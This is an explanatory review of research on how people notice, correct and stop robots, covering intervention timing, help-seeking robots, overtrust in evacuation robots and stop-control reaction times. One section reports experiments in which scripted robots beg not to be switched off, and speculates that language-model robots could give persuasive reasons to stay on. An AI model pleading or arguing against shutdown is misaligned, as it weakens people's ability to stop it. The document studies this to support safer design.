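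People can notice a robot's mistake sooner when the robot shows what it plans to do. In *Mirror Eyes*, the robot's screen eyes could display an image of the object it was attending to. When the robot went for the wrong object, participants took an average of 4.7 seconds to stop it with these images and 5.5 seconds with plain eyes. Nobody had told them what the eyes were for. However, most of them were students and researchers in science and engineering.

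### What people think is worth correcting

People who notice a robot behaving oddly still have to decide whether to correct it. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked 34 people online how they would help a robot that was still learning. Each watched six videos from early, middle and late in the training of two simulated robots. One robot had to clean up patches of dirt without breaking any vases, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table towards a patient. After each video, participants described in their own words what they would do, giving 204 answers in total. They could not intervene, because the researchers wanted to know how people would like to correct a robot before they had to adapt to its reactions.

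The TOSS framework sorts participants' answers into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is the behaviour that prompts someone to step in, an objective is what the person wants to change, a signal is how the person tells the robot, and a strategy is the overall approach. Participants weighed triggers on several scales at once, including whether a fault was a habit or a one-off and whether it got in the way of what they wanted. They also judged the robot against either its own past performance or the demands of the task.

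That last choice could matter for safety. In some answers, people said the medicine robot aimed better than before, while in others they complained that it never touched the box. Both can be true of the same robot. A care assistant who compares a robot with how it did last week may let it continue a job it still does badly.

Many answers did not involve correcting the robot. Some participants wanted to give it better sensors, and some wanted to remove a few of the vases. Haidilao's staff did much the same when they moved their robot to the entrance. Others would have stepped in before anything went wrong. Some would have done nothing, either because they expected the robot to solve the problem or because they had run out of ideas. To an observer, both groups would seem not to have noticed the problem.

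The participants described what they would do, and people often act differently when a machine is moving in front of them. One researcher did the main sorting of the answers, although colleagues reviewed it. The robots were also learners, and people expect learners to make mistakes. Hilpert and colleagues call the framework a starting point and plan to test it with live robots.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their own earlier finding that people correct a robot sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when it seems more competent. Perhaps a competent robot makes its intention so clear that any departure from it stands out.

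A recent study looked at people who correct a robot by grabbing its arm and pushing it the right way. Knowing when a person stepped in and the direction of their first push helped a model infer where they wanted the arm to go, though timing was of little use for working out the exact spot. A robot with this ability could finish a correction that a person had started, which would help someone who can see that the arm is heading for the wrong place but can't guide it accurately.

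### Steering a robot out of a tunnel

The most direct comparison of novices and experts comes from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, in which Yanran Jiang and four colleagues had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations, eleven had moderate experience, and five had a lot. Participants watched the robot's camera views and a map that grew as it moved, and were asked to help it cover as much ground as possible.

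Each person supervised four scenarios and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint, a marker on the map that tells the robot where to go. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The simulation ended as soon as the person placed the waypoint. The researchers then ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered as a result, and compared that with how much it would have covered if left alone.

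In three of the four scenarios, the robot got stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end, or near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the fourth, it kept moving, but late in the mission it turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. The researchers measured each person's timing from when the robot had been in trouble for ten seconds, a standard set by the scenario's designer.

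The novices, who relied on obvious cues, stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, and their timing varied less. More experienced people gave the robot longer to free itself. One expert later thought they should have waited even longer.

The novices were less good at choosing where to send the robot. Experts pointed it away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often set the waypoint at a poor angle, which led to detours, and in one scenario they directed the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising the difficulty. The area the robot covered after novices intervened did not differ significantly from the area it covered by itself (p = 0.13), and some of their interventions left the robot worse off. Experts and intermediates did significantly better than both the novices and the unaided robot.

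Whether the novices were wrong to intervene early depends on the job. In a tunnel, an unnecessary intervention wastes time the robot could have spent exploring, but intervening early would be a good habit for someone with a stop button beside a swinging robot arm.

The wrong-turn scenario was the only one in which the unaided robot did better than the people supervising it. Only a few participants noticed the bad choice. The robot looked busy, and nothing on the screen resembled a breakdown. A hospital robot carrying the wrong medicine along the correct route would also appear to be working normally.

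The novices' confidence did not match their results. They rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 for the experts and 4.2 for the intermediates. Only 19 of the 27 participants, including seven novices, gave a rating, so a few more answers could easily shift these averages. The study's design may also have contributed to the mismatch, because each simulation ended at the waypoint and participants never saw whether their help had worked. The people who guessed what Pepper could see got no correction either.

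The published p-values probably overstate the evidence for the difference in timing, though the difference may well be real. The 27 people each completed four scenarios, and the analysis appears to treat the resulting 108 runs as independent observations. It has 96 residual degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left after estimating the averages), which is 108 runs minus the 12 averages for three groups in four scenarios. But four runs by the same impatient person are not four separate pieces of evidence about novices. A comparison between groups of people should rest on the number of people, which would leave 24 degrees of freedom.

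The comparison with the unaided robot also has a weakness in its sample size. The degrees of freedom imply that the robot contributed only four observations, one for each scenario. That is too few to tell whether novices helped, so p = 0.13 doesn't show that they didn't. The overall test for differences in area covered gave p = 0.036, which is surprisingly weak given the p-values below 0.001 reported for some pairs of groups.

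These novices also differed from most people who find themselves beside a robot. They were research staff and doctoral students at an Australian science agency and a university, and they had watched an instruction video, practised placing waypoints and taken a quiz on the task. They worked far from the robot, so they did not have to dodge anything, and they had no customers to serve at the same time.

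People experienced at controlling robots don't always correct them well either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who were used to operating robots remotely could take over from a simulated robot while it learned. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, which is a reasonable cue. Judged against a fully trained version of the robot, their action was better than the one the learning robot would have taken in between 51.8% and 69.9% of corrections. The lower figure is little better than chance.

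### Letting the robot ask

Nearly all participants in the tunnel study said they would help if the robot asked, and most, especially the novices, preferred that it ask. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tried this with a real Spot robot and 20 people, most of them novices, recruited mainly through a research institution and a university. Each person supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking pictures of objects it had found, so they could not watch it all the time.

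In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it followed fixed rules and raised an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10 seconds. In the remaining session it used a rule learned from records of simulated missions, which estimated how much progress the robot would make by itself and how much a person's help would add. It asked for help mostly when it predicted little progress by the robot alone and a larger gain from a person's help. The order of the sessions varied at random.

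| Session | Area explored | Alerts | Alerts followed by useful help | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 569 m² | none | not applicable | 51.5 |
| Fixed rules | 596 m² | 17.0 | 47% | 43.8 |
| Learned rule | 678 m² | 10.7 | 63% | 39.5 |

The learned rule led to about 19% more exploration than sending no alerts. Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of why. The fixed rules produced about eight useful and nine wasted alerts per session, while the learned rule produced about seven useful and four wasted. People did not help more often under the learned rule, but they put less effort into alerts that led nowhere. An alert counts as wasted if the person ignored it or if their help brought no measurable progress, so the figures don't separate poor judgment by the robot from poor judgment by the person.

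Jiang and colleagues did not compare these sessions with sessions in which the robot had no supervisor, so the experiment shows that good alerts help a novice supervisor, but not whether the supervisor helps the robot. In a separate simulation, the robot covered 7.7 square metres more after help than it did when left alone in closely matched situations. That help came from a computer model of human operators, trained on data from the tunnel study, and it always arrived immediately.

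Participants again relied on visible signs, such as the robot slowing down or returning to areas it had already covered. They found alerts most useful when they were busy with the pictures. Their trust in the robot hardly differed between the sessions, even though its performance changed.

### One button for "something failed"

A robot can ask for help only when it can detect a problem. It can easily measure that it has stood still for 12 seconds, but it has no similar sign that it has misheard an order, so it will deliver the wrong drink. The customer is better able to catch this kind of mistake.

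Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, tested a way for customers to report a robot's failures. In a mock restaurant, a robot took and served orders, with a language model choosing its actions one at a time. In the second of two experiments, customers had a tablet with a single button that signalled only that something had failed. When a customer pressed it, the language model used the customer's order and a list of the robot's actions so far to infer what had probably gone wrong and make a new plan. If the robot was holding the wrong drink, for example, it would go and look for the right one.

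With this kind of redirecting, the customer only has to recognise the problem, and the robot works out the solution. In the tunnel study, a novice also had to find a good solution.

The robot completed 21 of 38 tasks without the button (55%) and 43 of 50 with it (86%). The button does not account for all of this gain. Customers pressed it eight times, rescuing eight tasks, but the robot completed the other 35 without a press, which is 70% of the 50 tasks.

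| | No button | Button available |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 38 | 50 |
| Succeeded without a press | 21 (55%) | 35 (70%) |
| Rescued by a press | none | 8 (16%) |
| Failed | 17 (45%) | 7 (14%) |

The success rate rose by about 31 percentage points, 16 of which came from the rescued tasks. The other 15 or so came from the robot doing better by itself in the second experiment, which had different customers. The button can't have caused that improvement directly, because nobody pressed it in those tasks. The customers may have spoken more clearly, or ordered things that the robot found easier to recognise. It could also be luck, since a gap between 55% and 70% is not unusual in samples this small, even when nothing has changed.

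The experiment also provides the missing figure needed to calculate how often intervention succeeds, which is the number of tasks that needed help. Of the 50 tasks, 15 needed help. Customers rescued eight and the other seven failed, giving a success rate of 53%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly four fifths.

There were eight presses and eight rescues, so the repair apparently worked every time somebody asked for it, and nobody pressed the button in the seven tasks that failed. Terashima and colleagues report that some customers did not notice the failure and that others, especially primary school children, tended not to use the button even when the robot failed. The children also found the robot's next action harder to predict than the adults did, and the researchers think this made it difficult for them to judge when to step in.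 The paper does not give a count for each reason, although the remedy depends on the reason. Someone who missed the mistake needs a robot that shows more clearly what it is doing, while a child who saw it but was unsure what to do might only need encouragement.

Customers with the button also reported less anxiety about the robot, at 2.2 on a five-point scale against 3.1 for customers without the button, although hardly any of them pressed it. The researchers conclude that just having a way to correct the robot is reassuring. They may be right, but these customers also saw a robot that made fewer mistakes, which would make most people less anxious.

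The rate would probably be lower than 53% in real restaurants. The customers at this event watched the robot closely, and Terashima and colleagues expect people to catch fewer failures when they aren't watching all the time. Diners in conversation might not notice a mistake until the wrong plate arrives.

The button's name could also mislead users. One illustration in the paper labels it a "stop" button, although it is meant to make the robot replan and continue. That does no harm when the problem is a wrong drink, but a parent who pressed "stop" to keep the arm away from a child would need the robot to halt at once, and the experiment did not test whether it would.

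## Why do people hesitate to overrule a robot or switch it off?

In the mock restaurant, some customers did not press the button even when the robot had failed. People have ordinary reasons for letting a machine continue, such as the nuisance of restarting it. Researchers have mostly studied two other reasons, which are that the robot asks people not to switch it off or that people assume it knows better than they do.

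### A robot that asks to stay on

The clearest evidence on robots that plead to stay on comes from Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Participants planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies (a "Wizard of Oz" study). Afterwards, a voice from a loudspeaker told participants that saving the data might take some time and that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot then protested, "Please do not switch me off!", and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

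Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on. Of the 42 whose robot stayed silent, only one did. People who tried to switch the robot off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after the plea, compared with 4.7 seconds when the robot was silent. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the plea almost certainly caused the difference.

The ten-second average leaves out some of the delay because timing started only after the robot had finished speaking, and it excludes the 13 people who never pressed the button. Waiting times also varied much more with the plea than without it (standard deviations of 11.6 and 2.3 seconds), so a few people who heard the plea must have waited a very long time while others barely paused.

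Participants rated the announcement 2.9 on average on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), and three of those who left the robot on explained that they had thought the choice was theirs. Leaving it on was therefore not disobedience. A waiter whose manager shouts "turn it off", by contrast, has been given a direct order.

Two other experiments gave people an instruction. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with iCat, a tabletop robot with a movable face. The robot made either good or poor suggestions, and it either asked politely to make them or insisted that it was its turn. Participants knew beforehand that they would have to switch it off and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged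 to stay on. Participants had to turn a dial to switch it off, and its speech slowed as the dial turned.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it was intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it was unintelligent and disagreeable. These averages come from groups of eight and eleven people, and the researchers urge "great care" with the results. The experiment can't show how much the begging mattered, because the robot begged in every group.

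Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students in Hungary to switch off a NAO robot at the end of a short task. As each student went to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) left it on.

| Experiment | Experimenter's words | Robot's plea | Left it on | Average pause |
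|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | An order, at that moment | Always | 0 of 38 | 11.8 to 34.5 seconds, depending on the group |
| Horstmann and colleagues, silent robot | An option | None | 1 of 42 | 4.7 seconds |
| Horstmann and colleagues, pleading robot | An option | Always | 13 of 43 | 10.0 seconds |
| Őrsi and colleagues | An order, before the task | Always | 35 of 106 | 19.6 seconds |

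The pauses are not directly comparable. Bartneck's team timed people until they had turned the dial all the way, Horstmann's until the first press, and Őrsi's until the person had decided either way.

The 35 students also include people who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do, so the figure mixes refusals with requests for guidance. Someone who goes to ask a manager whether to stop a robot hasn't refused, but the robot keeps moving in the meantime. Such requests may partly explain why a third of the students in Hungary left the robot on when everyone in Bartneck's experiment switched it off. The Hungarian students could consult an experimenter behind a partition, whereas Bartneck's participants were alone with the robot and had heard the order seconds before. This is only a guess, because the robots, countries and years also differed.

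In his doctoral thesis, *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (2024), Őrsi concludes that a significant share of people will obey an unexpected request from a humanoid "regardless of context". He bases this on three versions of his own task and on Horstmann's experiment, in each of which about a third of people obeyed. But all of them were young adults in a laboratory with the same model of robot. Őrsi's study is a fairly good replication of the original finding, but it is only weak evidence of how a nurse would respond to a delivery robot.

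### Pity, puzzlement and fear of breaking it

The 14 people who left the robot on in Horstmann's study could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, one was surprised by its plea, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. One of those last two, a 23-year-old woman, wrote that she was not sure how to operate it.

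The usual explanation is the media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers and other media. If so, people should find it hardest to switch off a robot that has been friendly to them. Bartneck's results fit this, since people hesitated longer over an agreeable robot. He and his co-authors suggest that people were returning a favour to a robot that had helped them in the game. They think it less likely that people hesitated because a clever robot looked more expensive. The warning about erasing the robot's memory could also have made people hesitate, since they may not want to destroy months of a researcher's work.

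Horstmann's results fit the theory less well. The robot joked and talked about itself with half of the participants and stuck to the task with the others, but this difference in style had no significant effect on how many people left it on. Among those who heard the plea and then tried to switch it off, people with the impersonal robot waited longer, at 14.4 seconds against 6.2. The researchers think the plea confused them because nothing in the robot's earlier behaviour had prepared them for it. People who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards but did not hesitate longer. Participants who were keen on technology hesitated longer after a plea, perhaps because they were curious about what the robot would say next.

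A pause can therefore mean that somebody is puzzled or curious. A ten-second delay is equally bad for safety whether it comes from curiosity or pity, but the remedy is different. Someone who pities the robot might be helped by Bartneck's remark, in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, that today's robots "do not care", while someone who is puzzled needs to have seen the behaviour before.

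Being in charge helped only a little. About the same share of the students in Hungary left the robot on whether they had directed it during the task, worked with it as an equal or only talked to it. Those who had directed it were quicker to reject its plea, but the ones who gave in took longer to do so. Students who felt tense about the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. Those with negative attitudes to robots were more likely to switch it off, but only in a statistical model that the researchers had reached by trying several versions. A simple comparison found no significant difference.

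Manufacturers can avoid this problem by not having robots plead. That is easy when every line is scripted, as in these three experiments, but harder when a language model composes the robot's speech. The experiments' results could imply either more or less hesitation with such a robot. People might be less surprised when a robot that has chatted fluently for a month objects, which on Horstmann's figures would shorten their pause. But the robot could also answer back and give a reason that suits the listener. A waiter would probably hesitate longer if it said "I'm nearly finished, and the soup is hot" than if it said it was afraid of the dark.

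Fear of doing something wrong could matter more at work than it did in the laboratory. Only two of Horstmann's participants mentioned it, and six of the 106 students in Hungary said something similar, such as "I was afraid of ruining it." But an experimenter had just explained the robot to them and would have taken responsibility for any damage. A new employee using her boss's expensive robot has more to worry about.

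The way a robot moves as it switches off can also upset people. In *It was Tragic* (2025), Oberlender and Erel had 40 undergraduates sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm seemed to follow what they were doing. The researcher then asked them to switch the arm off to "prevent overheating". For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as robot motors usually do, and 17 of the 20 described the shutdown in negative terms such as "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up before switching off, and only three of the 20 described it negatively.

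Everyone saw the arm collapse only after pressing the switch, so the experiment doesn't show that the sight makes people hesitate. The researchers did not test repeated switch-offs, but an employee who has seen a humanoid crumple to the floor could well hesitate the next time. The slow fold is a pleasant way to shut a robot down at the end of a shift, but it is unsuitable for stopping an arm that is hitting someone.

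### Trying to switch it off and failing

Retellings of Horstmann's experiment tend to leave out that many participants had trouble switching the robot off. Of the 71 who tried, 36 succeeded at the first attempt, 27 needed two or three attempts, and eight needed between four and seven. Eleven needed help from the experimenter, who offered it only when a participant was obviously trying to switch it off.

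The robot's design explains much of this hesitation. Pressing the button once, as people would press an emergency stop, produced a brief status report, and people had to hold it down to shut the robot off. The experimenter had explained this at the start, but only in passing, among several other functions, and without saying that they would need it. One participant had completely forgotten how to shut the robot off.

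Of the 85 participants, 60 (71%) switched the robot off unaided, 11 tried but couldn't do it by themselves, and 14 never tried. Nearly as many people had trouble with the button as chose not to press it, even though the room was quiet and the robot was stationary. The researchers don't report the attempts separately for each group, so it is unclear whether the plea flustered people. The times of 10.0 and 4.7 seconds cover only the period up to the first press, whether or not it worked, so the robot stayed on longer for many participants.

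It makes sense to require people to hold down a robot's power button, since a single press could easily be an accident and the button isn't meant as an emergency stop. But staff will use it in an emergency if the robot has no other control or they don't know of one. Someone who presses it three times with no result may look to an observer just like someone who can't decide whether to switch the robot off.

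### Following a robot through smoke

Sometimes people don't overrule a robot because they don't think they should. They may overtrust it, meaning they rely on it more than its performance justifies. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech, did the most to show that people overtrust evacuation robots.

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a university's account of its own experiment, describes how volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some participants, steered it into the wrong room and then round in two circles. Once the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set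 off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those mistakes to put people off. With a sample this small, the share of people who would refuse could still be as high as about one in nine.

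They then ran smaller tests with other kinds of failure. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told participants it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way during the emergency. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives totals for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the 26 from the main experiment leaves 16 people in the smaller tests, of whom 11 followed, two waited and three left.

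According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. A failure a few minutes earlier did not make them question it, nor did being told by a person that it had broken down. Even the obvious errors had only a partial effect, since most of the people the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in. With 16 people spread over several tests, the sample is too small to show how much each type of failure matters.

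The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. Alan Wagner, one of them, said people seem to believe that robots "know more about the world than they really do". People similarly overestimated what Pepper could see, but in Wagner's study they acted on their belief.

Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, however, even though it had got lost earlier. Smoke filled the hallway that led to the familiar door, and a building's emergency robot might well have information about another way out. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because people could see for themselves that the advice was bad.

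Later studies found that people also follow robots that have not malfunctioned. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The experiment did not test whether people would follow a robot they had already seen fail.

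Computer simulations have given more mixed results. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In the simulated emergencies of *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people ignored the robot and followed a crowd running to a different exit. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people were more likely to go against the crowd if the robot explained its directions. Such explanations are useful if the robot is right, but a fluent one could also make a faulty robot more persuasive.

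Other people's influence can also work in the robot's favour. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone let it in, compared with ten of 14 groups. The study was small, but it took place in a real setting, and it suggests that managers cannot count on several employees being more sceptical than one.

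Some designers have concluded that robots should not lead evacuations. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust among the reasons to prefer robots that keep out of people's way. That would prevent people from following a broken guide robot, but a working one could no longer help someone who is lost.

### Would people hesitate in real danger?

In the switch-off experiments, leaving the robot on did no harm, because NAO had finished its task and was only sitting or standing there. None of the three experiments shows that people would leave a robot on while it was swinging its arms at a child, and the Cupertino staff ran towards their robot. The plea experiments are more relevant to early, ambiguous moments, when a robot is behaving oddly but nobody has been hurt yet.

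The samples could bias the results in either direction. Most of Horstmann's participants were students on technical courses, and the robot's plea to stay on did not make people with little interest in technology or a poor opinion of robots slower to switch it off. The public may hesitate less than these students did. But people who know little about robots are probably more afraid of breaking one.

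Participants also trust the experimenter. People in a university building may assume that nobody would really put them in danger, and follow the robot because it is part of the study. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that a convincing sham emergency is hard to stage because people know they are in an experiment. In a later study, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, people in virtual reality chose exits much as people had in a real building with a real alarm. The researchers take this as support for using virtual reality, but it could also mean that people in the real building were no more frightened than those in virtual reality.

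Participants' trust in the experimenter makes it harder to tell how much they trust the robot itself. This matters less for the practical concern that people won't stop a robot when they should, because workers can trust their employer in the same way. A care assistant may leave a robot running on the assumption that the care home would not have bought a dangerous one, just as a student in an experiment follows a robot down a corridor on the assumption that the experimenter would not use a dangerous one.

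Public escalators show how people respond to real danger when there is no robot to pity or obey. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), law professor Perez describes the escalator stop button as the simplest case of its kind. The hazard is easy to recognise, anyone may press the button without asking permission, and pressing it is generally safe.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. None of the riders pressed the marked stop button, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

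The video can't show what the riders were thinking. Some may have taken him for drunk or asleep, and each may have assumed that someone else had called for help. The two who pulled at him clearly saw that he needed help, but they didn't press the button. The Cupertino employees also grabbed the robot before anyone managed to deactivate it. People in a hurry may grab whatever is moving or whoever is hurt without thinking of the controls. If so, practice pressing the button would help more than a bigger label.

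We can't tell from one death how often onlookers fail to act, and cases in which somebody pressed the button at once don't make the news. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But those conflicts were between people, and bystanders didn't have to remember a button to step in.

Reluctance may not be the main obstacle to stopping machines that act by themselves. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reports of harm involving AI and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, they mostly lacked the technical means in cases of physical harm and the legal authority in cases of economic and social harm. Incident reports rarely record whether a bystander thought of intervening, so this coding can't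 measure hesitation.

Perez also points out that people can press a stop button when they shouldn't, and that an escalator that halts without warning can injure its riders. Some hesitation is therefore reasonable. A waiter has good reason to wonder whether a humanoid will fall on a customer when it loses power, but he should have been told the answer before the robot started dancing.

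## How quickly can a person stop a robot, and where should the stop control be?

After a person decides to stop a robot, it keeps moving while they operate the stop control. Reaction time is the time from the start of a hazardous movement to the person's operation of the stop control. Stopping distance is how far the robot travels during that time and while braking. Most of the measurements come from factory research in the 1980s and early 1990s, when engineers worried about technicians who stood beside a robot arm to program it. Many of the participants were students or volunteers with no experience of robots, so the results are more relevant to non-specialists, such as waiters working near a robot, than the factory setting suggests. However, most participants knew that a fault was coming, which a waiter would not.

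### Perceiving, deciding and moving

In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) split reaction time into three parts:

reaction time = time to perceive + time to decide + time to move the hand

Perceiving means detecting the movement and recognising that it could be dangerous. This typically takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, and longer in extreme conditions. The time depends on the arm's speed, size and direction, how well the arm stands out from its background, and what else the person is doing.

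*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested several of these factors on five students and four industrial workers, who watched a robot while doing another task. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when the task was demanding, when the movement began at the edge of their vision, and when the lighting was 10 lux, about what a candle gives at 30 centimetres. Above 100 lux, more light made no difference. A waiter taking an order in a dim restaurant, with the robot off to one side, faces all three conditions.

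Hearing doesn't make up for not seeing a robot. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, put a small robot arm out of people's sight in a room about as quiet as an office. People missed 30% of its starts at half a metre and 50% at one and a half metres. When they did hear it at half a metre, they took 0.89 seconds to respond, compared with 0.61 seconds when they could see it and 0.49 seconds when they had a hand on it.

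For the decision, Helander and colleagues used signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a real signal from harmless variation. A person can make two kinds of error, missing a dangerous movement or stopping a safe one. How suspicious a movement should look before it is worth pressing the button depends on how common dangerous movements are and how much each error costs. In a simplified form:

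threshold = (safe movements ÷ dangerous movements) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed danger)

At a threshold of 1, a person should press stop as soon as the movement looks more like a fault than like normal operation. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is about 1. If a needless stop becomes ten times as bad, for example during the lunch rush, the threshold rises to about 10 and the person should wait for much clearer evidence of a fault. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can push the threshold too high. A manager can lower it by telling staff that nobody will be blamed for stopping the robot unnecessarily.

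The third part, moving the hand, follows Fitts' law, a well-tested rule about how long people take to reach a target:

time to move = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and k is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. If k is 0.1 seconds, a hand 10 centimetres from a 2.5-centimetre button needs about 0.22 seconds to reach it. From 40 centimetres, the hand needs about 0.40 seconds to reach the same button and about 0.25 seconds to reach a 7.6-centimetre one. The formula assumes that the person knows where the button is and can reach it without taking a step.

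Helander and colleagues proposed the model mainly as a framework for experiments, and tested only a small part of it. Nine men watched an arm repeat the same stroke and hit a button when it overshot its target. They reacted in about 0.40 seconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and in about 0.25 seconds at 45 centimetres per second, presumably because a faster arm is visibly past its target sooner. The faster arm still travelled further before stopping, 10.9 centimetres compared with 6.

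Other experiments did not find that people react faster to a faster robot. Speed made no difference to the reaction times of Fukaya's participants, who had a hand on the robot and felt it start. In a Korean experiment, *Safe Speed Limit of Robot Arm During Teaching and Maintenance Work* (1993), people reacted slightly more slowly as the robot's speed increased. It would be unwise to design a robot on the assumption that people will react faster when it moves faster.

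### How far the robot travels

If a robot moves at a steady speed v, the person takes a time t to operate the stop control, and the robot then brakes at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance covered while the person reacts, and the second is the distance covered while the robot brakes.

The most useful reaction times come from a 1984 experiment by Noboru Sugimoto and colleagues in Japan, which Helander and Karwan (1987) describe in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*. Eleven people, most of them students, pressed a button on a hand-held controller to make a robot arm rise. The arm came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it. The researchers added two standard deviations to allow for slower people, which gave 1.42 seconds.

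An arm moving at 14 centimetres per second travels about 7 centimetres in 0.53 seconds and about 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds, and braking adds little at this speed. The researchers estimated that a technician's face would be 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm, so nearly everyone who tried to stop it at this speed would do so in time. If reaction times were normally distributed, about one in 44 would be longer than 1.42 seconds. The true share could be higher, because real reaction times tend to include a few very slow ones.

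Accounts differ on how participants stopped the arm. Helander and Karwan's full report says they released a button they were already holding, while the shorter paper by Helander and colleagues says they pushed a stop button. If they only had to let go, the figures don't include time to reach for a button, and someone who had to find a separate one would be slower.

With the same reaction times, a delivery robot travels much farther before it stops. The table assumes that the robot travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The last row adds 8 seconds for a waiter to take out a phone, unlock it, find the robot's app and press "stop". The 8 seconds is an assumption made for illustration.

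| Person | Time to operate the control | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction, control at hand | 0.53 s | 0.53 m | 0.5 m | 1.03 m |
| Slow reaction, control at hand | 1.42 s | 1.42 m | 0.5 m | 1.92 m |
| Slow reaction, app to find first | 9.42 s | 9.42 m | 0.5 m | 9.92 m |

The robot in the last row would travel far enough to cross many dining rooms before it stopped. For a robot that dances on the spot, like the one in Cupertino, the number of times its arms still swing in those nine seconds matters more than how far it travels.

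Even when the control is at hand, the robot covers about three quarters of its stopping distance while the slow person reacts. Stronger brakes could save half a metre at most, and they might topple a legged robot or spill the soup. Halving the robot's speed would cut the stopping distance from 1.92 metres to about 0.84.

The braking rate also needs to be looked up or measured, since it varies between robots. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, an appendix to a robot manual, gives separate graphs for each model and warns that the results depend on the robot's settings.

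### How slow is slow enough?

Based on Sugimoto's calculation, a Japanese safety association recommended that robot arms move no faster than 14 centimetres per second while someone is programming them. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, proposed a limit of 15. The American and international standards allowed 25, which Helander and Karwan call "clearly arbitrary". Based on his experiment, Beauchamp suggested 17 for robots without a dead-man switch, a control that lets the robot move only while someone holds it. The limit from the Korean experiment was about 25.

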